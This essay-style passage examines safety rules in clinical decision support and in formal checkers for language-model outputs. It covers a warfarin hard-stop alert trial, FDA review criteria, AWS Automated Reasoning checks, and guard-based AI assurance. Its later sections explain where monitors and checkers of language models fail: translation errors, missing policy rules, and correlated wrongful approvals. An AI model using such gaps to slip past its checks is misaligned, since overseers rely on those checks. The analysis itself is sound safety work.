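Suppose a hospital uses 100 drugs. Doctors can combine them in 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, far too many for experts to review one at a time. If the developers instead record whether each drug causes or worsens each of 20 serious side effects, they need only 2,000 entries. The general rule can then find any two drugs that threaten the same organ. Adding a new drug requires 20 more entries, whereas with a list of dangerous pairs, someone would have to compare the new drug with all 100 existing ones.

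But this works only for drugs that share a recorded side effect. It would not detect that aspirin makes interferon alpha-2a less effective, or that the order of two drugs can be dangerous. According to Hammond and colleagues' review, doctors give the cancer drug taxol before cisplatin because the reverse order can cause a severe shortage of neutrophils. Someone has to discover such interactions and record them separately. The rules can therefore find only combinations of known hazards, including combinations nobody foresaw. Abbott's aircraft model had a similar limit and could not diagnose an engine failure caused by heavy rain.

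Missing information about the patient is equally dangerous. If another hospital gave the cisplatin and the system has no record of it, the first version of the rule does not prohibit gentamicin, because a simple rule engine treats missing facts as false. A safer system would ask whether the patient has recently received any drug that can damage the kidneys, and would not recommend gentamicin until someone answered. In an emergency, however, there may be no time to find out.

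Fox and Khan describe a fictional patient with diabetes and high blood pressure who becomes short of breath. Her doctor is unsure whether the standard asthma treatment is safe with her other conditions. A program searches a store of medical knowledge, finds no problem, and helps the doctor proceed. But this result is reassuring only if the developers recorded the relevant hazards and the patient's records are complete.

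The gentamicin rule is also less useful when every option is harmful. Suppose the invented patient is allergic to ceftazidime and no other antibiotic is suitable. The rule's last condition, that an alternative exists, is then false, so the rule no longer prohibits gentamicin. This may be the right outcome, because an untreated infection could kill him. But the rule also gives the doctor no warning in the situation where one is most needed.

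Removing the last condition would leave him without treatment, since the system would then reject gentamicin because of his kidneys and ceftazidime because of his allergy. This would not solve the problem, because he has no fail-safe state, unlike an aircraft that is still on the ground.

A better system would compare the harms. If the infection would kill 20 of 100 such patients without treatment, while gentamicin would cause lasting kidney damage in 10 and kill one, most doctors would probably give gentamicin. The system could recommend it with a warning, and use the first rule in Hammond and colleagues' list to add fluids that help protect the kidneys. But someone still has to estimate the risks and decide how to weigh kidney damage against death, because a logic with a preference operator can only record that decision.

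For some choices, people disagree about what counts as harm. Coiera (2017), in *First compute no harm*, argues that simple safety rules soon become unhelpful in healthcare, and gives the example of a dying patient. Withdrawing aggressive treatment may hasten death, but continuing it may be futile. A rule against hazardous actions does not determine what to do unless someone has already decided which outcome is worse.

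Fox's claim was more limited than the European proposal's. He told Muehlhauser that existing techniques would help make specialist systems reliable in situations their designers could anticipate. He saw no convincing reason to believe that these techniques could guarantee the safety of a much more general medical AI, which would face hazards its designers had not anticipated.

### Use in hospitals

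PROforma reached routine medical use. By 2014 the breast cancer team at the Royal Free Hospital in London had used a PROforma system for about four years in its meetings to discuss each patient's treatment. Fox and Khan called the results for compliance with clinical guidelines very promising. The NHS Choices symptom checker, which helped the public decide whether to seek urgent care, also used PROforma.

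The safety methods spread less successfully than the language. In 2014 Fox told Muehlhauser that he had tried to get commercial systems to carry out active safety management but had not gained the support he needed. He had expected AI developers to accept a duty to demonstrate safety, as drug companies do, but found that for commercial suppliers "safety always takes a back seat" to winning and keeping customers. He concluded that AI would probably need regulation like the drug industry's.

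Cost was one reason for the resistance. Fox and Thomson acknowledged that rigorous methods require scarce skills and can make medical software less attractive to develop. They therefore proposed matching the amount of safety work to the risk. A system that might recommend an unsuitable drug would be in the highest of four risk levels. One that might overlook a separate illness would be in the second, and one that might fail to anticipate a later problem would be in the third. Developers of systems in these three levels would analyse the hazards in detail and show by testing that they had dealt with each one. Only systems with no identifiable effect on illness or death would be exempt.

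Bisson (2026), in *Ethical Governance of Medical AI Agents*, asks how to uphold principles such as avoiding harm when systems built on language models may soon take part in medical decisions with little or no human supervision. Fox and Khan had earlier asked much the same about PROforma, though a doctor could at least read its options, arguments and safety conditions.

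## A drug-interaction alert that clinicians could not easily override: a randomized trial

Safety rules can also apply to decisions that a doctor has already made. In many hospitals, clinicians enter drug orders into a program that warns them if a drug interacts with another the patient is taking. They can usually dismiss the warning. In 2006 Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a trial of a stricter alert, which blocked the order. They published the results in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the block worked and why the trial ended early.

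### Warfarin and an antibiotic

The alert was for the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but its effective dose is close to its harmful dose. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin*, a Swedish study, lists bleeding in the gut and the brain among warfarin's common serious effects. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic that slows the breakdown of warfarin in the liver, so the same dose of warfarin has a stronger effect. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

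Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two drugs together, but some kept prescribing the combination. Strom and Schinnar report that the trial included 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals (1,872 resident physicians and 99 nurse practitioners). The researchers randomly assigned 985 to the new alert and 986 to a control group, which saw no new alert and relied on the pharmacists' calls as before. The researchers counted the control group's orders that would have triggered the alert.

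In the alert group, a window appeared with the message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The instructions depended on which drug the clinician was ordering:

- A clinician ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic had to stop the antibiotic before the warfarin order could go through.
- A clinician who urgently needed to order the antibiotic had to contact the hospital pharmacy.

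Clinicians could also bypass the block without a pharmacist by entering that they were prescribing the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems. They did this for only seven alerts. Strom's team called their alert "nearly" a hard stop, which Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) define in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* as an alert that either prevents an action altogether or requires a third party to override it.

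### The effect on prescribing

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert.

| | Blocking alert | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians whose orders met the alert's conditions | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 (not shown) |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

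The adjusted odds ratio for reordering was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.045 to 0.33. The adjustment allowed for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts from the same person. The unadjusted figures give almost the same result:

$$\frac{83/111}{128/20} \approx 0.12.$$

Another order followed 42.8% of alerts in the alert group and 86.5% in the control group. Roughly halving the rate is a large effect for a change to one screen. Strom and Schinnar describe it as an 88% lower likelihood of reordering, but the 88% refers to the odds. The proportion of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end.

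The outcome measure has an important weakness because it does not distinguish a clinician who gives up on a drug the patient needs from one who rightly chooses a different drug. The ten-minute limit may also favour the alert, because a pharmacist's call to someone in the control group could come after it. The measure does not show how many patients bled, and Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that finding out would have required a further review of the records of patients who received both drugs.

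### Four delayed treatments

The university's review board at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the control group, because its members were sure the alert would work. They approved the trial on condition that the researchers check every month for unintended effects, particularly delays in giving the antibiotic and accidental interruptions of warfarin.

The researchers found four such cases in the alert group:

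- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- One critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic needed to prevent an infection.
- One patient received warfarin one day late.
- One patient received warfarin three days late.

The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four was harmed. The board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial after about six of its planned seven months.

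If all four patients were among the 52 whose orders triggered the alert, the block delayed or prevented needed treatment for one in 13 of them. That is a high rate for a safety measure, although four cases are too few to estimate it precisely. These results do not show whether the alert did more harm than good, because the researchers had no count of the bleeding it prevented.

Doctors commonly use the antibiotic in the second case to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. If that was its purpose here, the alert window already contained an exception for the patient, but the exception could help only if the clinician noticed and used it. The wording of the message may also have contributed to the two warfarin delays. It directed clinicians to the pharmacy if they urgently needed the antibiotic, but it mentioned no such option for warfarin.

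### The requirement that was missing

The alert enforced a single safety property, that no patient should receive both drugs unless a pharmacist agreed or the pneumonia exception applied. It mostly did what its designers intended. But the designers had not given the system a second requirement, that patients should receive urgent treatment in time. If $\Delta_d$ is the longest acceptable delay for drug $d$, this requirement is

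$$\text{needs}(d,t) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{receives}(d,t') \text{ for some } t' \le t+\Delta_d.$$

A complete ban on the combination makes this requirement impossible to meet for a patient who urgently needs both drugs. A patient waiting for an antibiotic is not in a fail-safe state, as a stopped train is. The cancer adviser OaSiS handled this better in one respect, because its rule against worsening a side effect applied only if the patient had a safer alternative.

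Rules aimed at one hazard have increased others. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all the alerts improved prescribing, and that most of the studies that measured patients' outcomes also found a benefit. In one study of cardiac surgery, however, surgical infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to reduce unnecessary antibiotic use by shortening the courses given to prevent infection.

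### Alerts that clinicians can dismiss

Ordinary alerts avoid long delays because clinicians can override them and continue, but clinicians override most of them. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 articles, found that physicians overrode 90% of drug-interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, put the figure at 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Because the rates vary so much, neither average is a good prediction for a particular hospital.

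Clinicians can have a high override rate without being careless, because many alerts concern interactions that are minor or that the doctor is already monitoring. However, in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, estimates of the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so a designer cannot assume that clinicians dismiss only the unimportant warnings.

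The evidence that these alerts protect patients is also weak. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in total. Alerts modestly influenced prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval includes both a useful benefit and some harm.

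*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, is more favourable. It covers a broader range of medication alerts and finds moderately strong evidence that they reduce errors, but only weak evidence that they reduce injuries from drugs. Studies usually measured either benefits or harms, so the reviewers found the net benefit difficult to estimate. Strom's trial is unusual because the researchers looked for harm from the alert while measuring its effect.

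### Exceptions, referrals and time limits

A designer can choose something between a warning that clinicians ignore and a block that delays treatment. Suppose that 1,000 orders trigger an alert. In 900 of them, the doctor could safely replace one of the drugs, and in the other 100 the patient urgently needs both. The following invented comparison assumes that:

- clinicians dismiss 80% of ordinary alerts, whether or not the patient needs both drugs;
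- if they can declare an exception, they do so for every patient who needs both drugs and misuse it for 20% of the others;
- pharmacists answer 90% of referrals in time, and 10% of their answers are wrong.

| Design | Avoidable combinations that go ahead (of 900) | Urgent treatments withheld (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert that clinicians can dismiss | 720 | 20 |
| Block with no exceptions | 0 | 100 |
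| Block with an exception the clinician can declare | 180 | 0 |
| Block until a pharmacist approves | 81 | 19 |
| The same, but unanswered orders go through at a time limit | 171 | 9 |

With the exception, the system guarantees only that nobody receives both drugs unless a clinician has declared that both are necessary. If that declaration takes one click, the block may soon become an ordinary alert. The program could instead check the patient's records for evidence, such as a diagnosis of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. This would make false declarations harder, but it would also block the combination for patients whose diagnosis nobody had entered yet.

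Referral guarantees that a second person has approved the combination. The trial already offered this, but the clinician had to call the pharmacy. If the program sent every blocked order to the pharmacy automatically, a patient would still get a decision after their doctor had moved on to another case. Referral cannot guarantee a prompt decision if the pharmacy is busy or closed. In the example, no pharmacist answered in time for ten of the 19 withheld treatments.

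A time limit prevents those ten delays but lets another 90 avoidable combinations through. It caps the delay the block can cause but weakens the guarantee against the interaction. The program also has to hold the original order rather than cancel it, so that it can release the order when the time runs out.

When the time limit expires, the program should default to the action that would be less dangerous if it were wrong. For a patient with a severe infection, that may mean giving the antibiotic, reducing the warfarin and testing the patient's clotting the next day. For a patient who needs the antibiotic only as a precaution, the program could keep the order blocked and alert a senior doctor. The designers have to choose the default for each type of case by comparing the harms, a comparison missing from the original alert.

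### Later evidence on hard stops

Hard stops generally change what clinicians do. Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles about them, and most of the studies reported improvements in care, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which let the user continue after giving a reason. Three found that hard stops worked better, and the fourth found no difference. None compared how often the two types led to harmful events, so the studies show an advantage in compliance but don't establish one in safety.

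Some clinicians also found ways around the blocks. In one study, they avoided a template for clinical notes because it forced them to record the purpose of chemotherapy. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the block's threshold. This can be worse than an override, because the false entry stays in the record and other safety rules may rely on it.

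Users accepted hard stops more readily where developers had involved them, revised the design repeatedly and responded quickly to complaints. One hospital attributed acceptance to the rarity of its hard stops. This supports reserving hard stops for a few serious hazards, especially since each new one could cause delays.

### Whether a human reviewer can be part of the guarantee

Software that advises clinicians often depends on them to catch its mistakes. Under US law, decision-support software does not count as a medical device, and so avoids the rules for devices, if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that a health professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently and not rely primarily on the software.

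*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, the information it uses, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. A warfarin alert, for example, could name both drugs, link to the source for the bleeding risk, and show that the patient has had no recent clotting test.

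The FDA lists drug-interaction notices among the functions that can qualify, but it does not discuss hard stops. Under the third criterion, software must not be intended to "replace or direct" the professional's judgement. A hard stop may be harder to fit within this criterion, because a clinician who has reviewed the reasons and disagrees still cannot place the order.

In its guidance, FDA does not accept human review for urgent decisions. It explains that clinicians are unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice, and that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Clinicians may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, if a program estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events and meets the other conditions, FDA does not intend to regulate it as a device. FDA will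 regulate the program if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still has not defined when a decision becomes time-critical.

The fourth criterion concerns whether clinicians have the opportunity to review the advice. It does not set a minimum for how many errors they must catch, so meeting it does not establish a safety guarantee. For that, a designer needs to know

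$$P(\text{wrong advice followed}) = P(\text{advice is wrong}) \times P(\text{reviewer accepts it} \mid \text{advice is wrong}).$$

Suppose the software is wrong once in 1,000 cases. If reviewers accept 5% of its wrong recommendations, an error gets through once in 20,000 cases. If haste and automation bias raise that share to 50%, an error gets through once in 2,000 cases. Measuring reviewers' accuracy when they work alone is not enough to determine which figure applies, because the software's advice may influence them. Like the failures of two programs written from the same specification, the software's and reviewers' failures may not be independent.

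A hospital can enforce review by programming the system to hold an order until a pharmacist approves it. To find out whether pharmacists catch mistakes, the hospital could test them on simulated cases that include deliberately wrong recommendations. If they rejected all 59 randomly chosen errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of errors of that kind, provided they behave the same way in real cases. It would have to repeat the test, because people's responses can change after a few months, as they did in Strom's trial.

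## Language models checked by formal rules

Software can also do the reviewer's job. This is attractive when the adviser is a language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely words, because it has no rule base to inspect or prove correct. A company can instead write down the rules that every answer must satisfy and have a separate program check each answer against them.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing company, sells a checker of this kind under the name Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by its developers An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the checker works and how they tested it. Their example is a chatbot that helps an airline's customer service staff with refund policies. If the chatbot wrongly tells staff that a customer is eligible for a refund, the airline could face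 legal claims.

### From a written policy to a verdict

The company supplies its policy as an ordinary document. An example in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* concerns parental leave, and the process has five steps:

1. **Translate the policy.** Language models turn each passage into logical rules and a list of variables. One rule is that if an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, then the employee is eligible for parental leave.
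2. **Review the rules.** Experts can read the rules in structured English, try test questions and look at automatic warnings about contradictions. This step is optional.
3. **Translate the answer.** An employee writes that she is full-time and has worked for 18 months, and the chatbot replies that she is eligible. Language models turn this into two premises (full-time is true, months worked is 18) and one claim (eligible is true).
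4. **Compare translations.** Several language models translate the same exchange separately. If too few of the translations agree in meaning, the checker reports that the text is ambiguous.
5. **Test the claim.** An SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exist, compares the claim with the rules.

Let $M$ be the policy rules, $P$ the premises and $C$ the claim. The symbol $\models$ means that whatever stands on its right must be true if everything on its left is true. The solver's main verdicts are:

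| Verdict | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | $M \models \neg P$ | The premises contradict the rules |
| Invalid | $M \land P \models \neg C$ | The claim contradicts the rules |
| Valid | $M \land P \models C$ | The claim follows from the rules |
| Satisfiable | Neither $C$ nor $\neg C$ follows | The rules leave the claim open |

The solver checks that the employee's answer is valid by searching for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. Such a case would be a full-time employee with 18 months' service who is not eligible. The rule excludes this case, so the claim follows.

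The solver evaluates all the rules together, so their order makes no difference and it needs no conflict resolution. It can also detect contradictions like the one in Rushby's four rules. Given those rules and the premise that Q is true, it would report "impossible", and it would do the same if a longer chain of rules separated Q from the contradiction.

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the checks only return findings and do not block anything, so what happens next depends on the customer's application. To enforce a minimum competency requirement, the application would have to release only valid answers and have a fallback for the rest, such as a human adviser.

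### A park ticket for $35.40

A solver is most useful when several rules interact. In An and colleagues' main example, a senior citizen asks whether $35.40 is enough to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says it is not.

The usual admission fee is $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission fee with credits, which cost $0.60 each and are worth $1, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

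| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| Money spent, including the cost of credits | $32.50 | $32.13 |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor can get in by using credits, even though credits reduce the discount. The solver therefore returns "satisfiable", with one case in which the visitor can enter and another in which the visitor cannot. An and colleagues tried the same question on two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer. Newer models may well do the sum correctly, but a company would still have to check their answers to other questions.

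The result depends on how the checker translates the policy. "Final expense" could mean the money the visitor spends, as An and colleagues assume, or the admission fee of $38.13. On the second reading, the tax is $3.81 and the total with credits rises to $35.94. If seniors have to take the discount, $35.40 is too little either way on this reading, and the chatbot was right. The solver calculates correctly on both readings but cannot determine which one the park intended.

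### Errors that a faultless solver cannot detect

AWS says the solver's step is mathematically sound if the translation is correct, but warns that the translation may contain errors. The guarantee therefore depends on correctly translating both the policy and each answer.

The parental-leave rule shows how easily a translation can lose part of a policy's meaning. Suppose the intended policy was that *only* full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible. The rule grants leave to those employees but does not deny it to anyone else. If the chatbot tells someone with six months' service that he is eligible, the solver returns "satisfiable", because no rule forbids it. An application that blocked only invalid answers would release this one. The translation also needs a rule that anyone eligible is full-time and has more than 12 months' service.

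An error in translating the answer can make a wrong answer look valid. Suppose an employee says she joined the staff ten months ago after eight months as a contractor. If the language models add the two periods, the premise becomes 18 months of service. The solver then correctly proves that someone with 18 months' service is eligible, but she has only ten months' service.

Some of the text may not reach the solver, and a valid result covers only what the policy's variables can express. In an AWS example, someone claims he can submit homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the checker may find the claim valid. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, so an application should check for untranslated text before it releases an answer.

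Even a low rate of translation error matters when there are many answers. Suppose a language model gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 5,000 break the policy, and translation makes 1% of those look acceptable. The number that pass is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.005 \times 0.01 = 50,$$

although the solver has made no mistakes.

A missing policy rule can do more damage. If 200 of the 5,000 bad answers break a rule that the policy translation left out, all 200 pass. If 1% of the other 4,800 also pass, the total is 248. The company can stop all 200 by adding the rule, but the other 48 may have nothing in common. AWS helps reviewers look for omissions by linking each rule to the statements in the document that support it.

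The fallback can also weaken the check. AWS suggests sending a rejected answer back to the language model to correct, along with the rules it broke. This helps if the next answer is better. But if the model keeps giving wrong answers, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within ten attempts is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or nearly 10%. Designers should therefore limit the number of attempts before a person takes over.

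### Amazon's accuracy figures

An and colleagues tested the checker on a set of 1,689 statements called ConditionalQA-logic. Of these, 1,131 followed from the policy in question and 558 did not. The figures are the developer's own. They compared the checker with language models that judged the statements directly, without a solver:

| Method | Wrongly approved (of 558) | Correct but not approved (of 1,131) |
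|---|---|---|
| Checker, three translations must agree | 10 | 962 |
| Checker, two of three must agree | 14 | 940 |
| Checker, one translation | 27 | 814 |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 30 | 765 |
| One language-model judge with extended thinking | 49 | 509 |

At its strictest setting, the checker wrongly approved 1.8% of the statements that did not follow. It also failed to approve 85% of those that did, so an application that released only approved answers would hold back most of the correct ones.

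An and colleagues put the checker's "soundness" above 99%, but they do not use the word in its usual sense of valid reasoning. They define it as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals:

$$1 - \frac{10}{1689} \approx 99.4\%.$$

A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything could also score well if most answers were correct. In the example of a million answers, approving everything would let through all 5,000 bad ones and still score 99.5%. Soundness is different from the false positive rate, which was 1.8% in the later test. In an earlier version of the same paper, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) interpreted soundness above 99% as a sign that the false positive rate was near zero.

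The error rate among approved statements matters most to someone who receives an approved answer. The checker's strictest setting approved 179 statements, of which 10 (5.6%) were wrong. The three language-model judges approved 396, of which 30 (7.6%) were wrong. The difference between these rates could easily be chance. The checker let through far fewer wrong statements than the judges did, but much of that advantage came from approving fewer statements overall.

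The results also suggest that the translations do not fail independently. With one translation, the checker wrongly approved 4.8% of the statements that did not follow. If three translations had each failed independently at that rate, they would have failed together on

$$558 \times 0.048^3 \approx 0.06$$

statements, but there were 10 wrongful approvals. Some may have come from mistakes in the policy rules, which all three translations share. The language models may also misread the same difficult sentences, much as Knight and Leveson's students stumbled over the same parts of their task.

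### Finding mistakes in the translation

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) examines translations that are wrong but lead to the expected verdict. For example, a language model may write "less than" where the text says "more than", and the solver may still find that the conditions can all hold. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, collected 950 translations of 197 problems and used a solver to compare each with a reference translation. In 260 cases (27%), the verdict was the same but the meaning was different. The collection was a benchmark, so this rate does not indicate how often such errors occur in everyday use.

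The solver's verdict cannot reveal these errors because it is the same whether the translation is right or wrong. Singh and colleagues trained a language model to read the original problem and the translation and estimate whether they match. Given a randomly chosen faithful translation and a randomly chosen faulty one, the model scored the faithful one higher about 96% of the time. Counting how many of five translations agreed achieved 86% on the same measure, and using the verdict alone achieved 50%, which is no better than guessing.

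Another method is to translate a statement into logic, translate the result back into English, and then translate that English into logic again. If the two logical versions disagree, at least one step has gone wrong. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tested this method on two Texas legal codes in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026). But agreement does not prove that the first translation was right. If the first step turns "more than 12 months" into "at least 12 months", the other two steps may preserve the mistake. When Singh and colleagues tried a round-trip method on 488 of their translations, it ranked a faithful translation above a faulty one only 58% of the time. They were comparing it with their own competing method, on problems designed to expose this kind of error.

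Rules about the order of events add a further difficulty. For example, a driver may have to stop, wait for pedestrians and only then turn. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) translates such rules into temporal logic, which can represent the order in which things must happen. The method captured the necessary meaning in 83.9% of the sections of driving law examined, so about one in six still needed correction.

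*Position* (2026), which favours combining neural networks with symbolic solvers, argues that a learned model should not make the final decision, because even strong models accept too many wrong answers. Singh and colleagues' method is compatible with this, since a solver can still test the claim after the learned model has examined the translation. But the whole system then has only a statistical assurance, because a learned model decides whether the solver has been given a correct translation.

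### Guarding the AI or assuring it

In the 2025 revision of their report on AI assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways of making a system with AI components safe. In what they call the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that they can verify. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers use careful training, fine-tuning and testing to try to establish that the AI itself behaves well.

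Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the dependability perspective for critical systems. To assure a component to a very high standard, engineers need to understand how it works, and nobody understands a large neural network in enough detail. Testing can support a claim that failures are moderately rare, but not that they are extremely rare. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) criticises AI safety frameworks that try to reduce risk only by adjusting the AI model, and compares this approach to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

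But a guard depends on information about its surroundings. An unmanned aircraft that must stay within a certain area can have a simple guard, because a conventional navigation system measures its position. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians first has to detect them, which usually requires machine learning. Even perfectly verified rules for safe driving do not protect a pedestrian whom the guard has not detected. Bloomfield and Rushby call the aircraft "assuredly guarded" and the car "unassuredly guarded".

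Engineers can use a simpler guard, such as automatic emergency braking, but it covers fewer dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which these braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but completely ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. Because of these limits, they conclude that many systems need both perspectives, with AI-based guards that have simpler guards of their own.

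The solver in Amazon's checker is conventional software, but the checker depends on language models to interpret the text. This is the same difficulty the car has with pedestrians. A chatbot with this checker is unassuredly guarded by Bloomfield and Rushby's definition.

Sometimes designers can change the task so that a simpler guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track so it does not have to recognise other traffic. Similarly, an employer could take an employee's contract and start date from the personnel database instead of from her message. If the chatbot also had to choose "eligible" or "not eligible" from a menu, the checker would not need a language model to interpret the exchange. The chatbot would be less flexible, and someone would still have to make sure the policy rules and the database were correct.

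Formal rules are often easier to apply to a language model's actions than to its answers. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) is about turning written instructions for agents, which are language models that can operate other software, into enforceable rules. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200, and an agent requests a refund of $400. The checker can read the amount directly because it is already a number in the request. It can then look for the approval in the company's records instead of relying on the agent's claim that a manager agreed.

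A guard can sometimes work without full knowledge of what the AI is doing. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity can show whether a reactor is in a safe condition. The company in the refund example could likewise limit total refunds to $10,000 a day. It might still issue wrong refunds, but it would lose no more than that amount a day to them, even if every other check failed.

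Bloomfield and Rushby also give a reason to concentrate on what the rules require. They report that no modern aircraft accident has come from failing to verify that software met its safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that did not cover every danger. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not deal adequately with a fault in a single sensor. The equivalent for a language model would be a policy with a dangerous omission, which the checker could translate and enforce without error.

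### Automated supervision in nuclear plants

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned a report on these questions from Adelard, a safety consultancy. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) is advice to the regulator, not official guidance. It describes three kinds of automatic monitor:

- An environment monitor checks that the AI is working in the conditions for which its developers designed it.
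- A health monitor looks for signs of uncertainty inside the AI.
- A behaviour monitor checks that the AI's outputs stay within safe limits.

Each has weaknesses. The right conditions can be hard to define. For example, "adequate lighting for this camera" is harder to check than a temperature limit. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors that try to detect unfamiliar inputs. It also warns that an AI component's confidence score is at best an approximation, and that engineers should not treat it as a probability or use it to calculate reliability.

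The warning is relevant to Amazon's checker, which gives a translation a confidence of 1.0 when all the language models agree. That number measures agreement and does not guarantee that the translation is correct. In Amazon's test, all ten wrongful approvals in the strictest setting had met the requirement for full agreement.

Behaviour monitors are closest to the checkers that engineers have used for load plans and railway signals. According to Adelard, a conventional monitor is unlikely to have the correct output for every input, because if it did, the plant could use it instead of the AI. The backpack's lookup table was such a case. The monitor therefore usually has to enforce a range of outputs known to be safe. A narrow range is easier to verify but may remove much of the benefit of using AI.

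Adelard sees more promise where conventional software can test a complete proposal before anyone uses it, as a balance checker tests a load plan. An AI program that designs components could be useful even if most of its designs failed the test, as long as the test was reliable and there was time to try again.

During operation, there may be no time for another attempt. Every monitor needs a recovery strategy, and Adelard considers it unlikely that a conventional program could replace the AI, because the AI is there to do something conventional programs cannot. The monitor would therefore usually hand over to a human. That person may have trouble recognising an AI error, particularly if the output is plausible, so the plant's staff need to test the handover before relying on it.

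When engineers correct a conventional program, they can often show that the change affects only part of it, but Adelard warns that retraining a machine-learning component can change its behaviour in apparently unrelated ways, so test results apply only to the version tested. AWS lets customers keep a fixed version of their policy rules, but customers need to test the checker again if the language models that translate the answers change, even if the rules and the solver stay the same.
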